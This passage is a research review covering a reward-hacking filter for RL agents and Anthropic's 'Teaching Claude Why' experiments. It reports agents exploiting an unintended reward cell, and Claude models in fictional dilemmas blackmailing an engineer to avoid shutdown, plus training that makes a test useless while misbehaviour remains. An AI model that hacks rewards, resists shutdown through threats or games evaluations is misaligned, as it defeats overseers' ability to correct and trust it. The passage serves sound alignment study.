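Trainers could instead filter hacks out of the training data as the data is collected. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) does this for agents that learn from stored experiences. Each experience, called a transition, records a situation, an action, the reward and what happened next. Before storing a suspicious transition, the method makes two copies of the agent and trains them for the same number of steps, one with the transition and one without it. It then estimates how well each copy would perform, and stores the transition only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other.

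The score comes from what the agent has learned so far. For a trial run of n steps it is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ

where each r is the reward that the agent's own reward model predicts, γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards, and Q is the agent's estimate of everything after step n. These estimates stay frozen during the comparison, so the new transition can't change the standard by which the method judges it.

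One test environment requires the agent to push a box upwards. A cell at the bottom gives an unintended reward of 5, and the agent gets the most reward by collecting it repeatedly while pushing the box down. The first time the agent reaches the cell, the reward is far from what its reward model predicted, which triggers the check. The copy that learns from the transition starts to pursue the cell. The frozen estimates still rate pushing the box up higher, so that copy scores lower and the method discards the transition.

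Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four small grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. Ordinary agents learned to hack. Agents with the check did about as well on the intended task as agents trained on the true reward, and on three of the grid worlds they reached that level sooner. On the robot tasks they also did much better than agents that stopped learning after the initial training, so the check did more than preserve their existing abilities. These results are better evidence that a remedy helps a model learn the intended behaviour than most inoculation experiments provide, because the ordinary agents differed only in lacking the check.

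The agent first needs experience without any hacks, because otherwise the method's estimates can't be used to distinguish progress from hacking. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected this experience in versions with the loophole removed. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they were unlikely to trigger the hack. Someone who believes in path dependence would train the same way, establishing the intended behaviour first and then protecting it. Contaminated early data could undermine the check, since an estimator fitted to data like Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuning set might count hacking as progress.

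Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the estimate of each copy's true performance is never off by more than ε, the method always rejects a transition that would lower performance by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The guarantee covers one transition at a time, so many small losses could still add up. In most of the experiments, the method used the environment's exact dynamics for its trial runs, which a developer would rarely have. None of the experiments involved language models, where training two copies to judge a single attempt would take a lot of compute.

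### Teaching reasons as well as cases

A model trained directly on the situations that worry its developers can learn an easy proxy, which is to behave well in situations of that kind without learning the principle behind the good behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, ran into this problem while trying to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these dilemmas, the model has a strong goal and could pursue it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down.

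They first generated thousands of similar scenes and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation. To improve the responses, they gave the model that wrote them instructions about values such as honesty and transparency, then removed these instructions before training. The new responses reached the same decisions but discussed the ethics more. In another dataset, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

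| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenes, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenes, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of similar scenes, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated behavioural audit. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenes like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such scenes, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on scenes like the test can therefore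 make the test useless as a warning sign while much of the misbehaviour remains.

It is less certain that the reasons themselves made the difference. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, misbehaviour on the test was 19% instead of 1%. The rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

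The results also don't show that learning the narrow rule blocked the broader one. Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was mostly a gap in training. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so in scenes where it could use software tools, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including stories about dangerous AI. If so, the model needed a wider range of lessons, and no early solution was blocking it from learning them. A removal experiment could check this by training one model on the narrow scenes and then the advice data, training another on the advice data alone, and comparing how quickly they improve on the audits.

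Broader training did help in another experiment, where documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although they weren't written to resemble the test. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is mild evidence that the effects of good early training persist. But that reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment didn't test whether the benefit would survive training that rewarded an easy proxy.

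Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Results are more encouraging where the failure is easy to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents optimised several benchmarks at once, which makes it harder to succeed with a trick that suits only one.

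Neither approach removes a proxy from the reward. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to reduce the risk of a model learning to hack in environments that encourage hacking. They write that developers also need rewards consistent with the behaviour they are trying to teach to reduce that risk.
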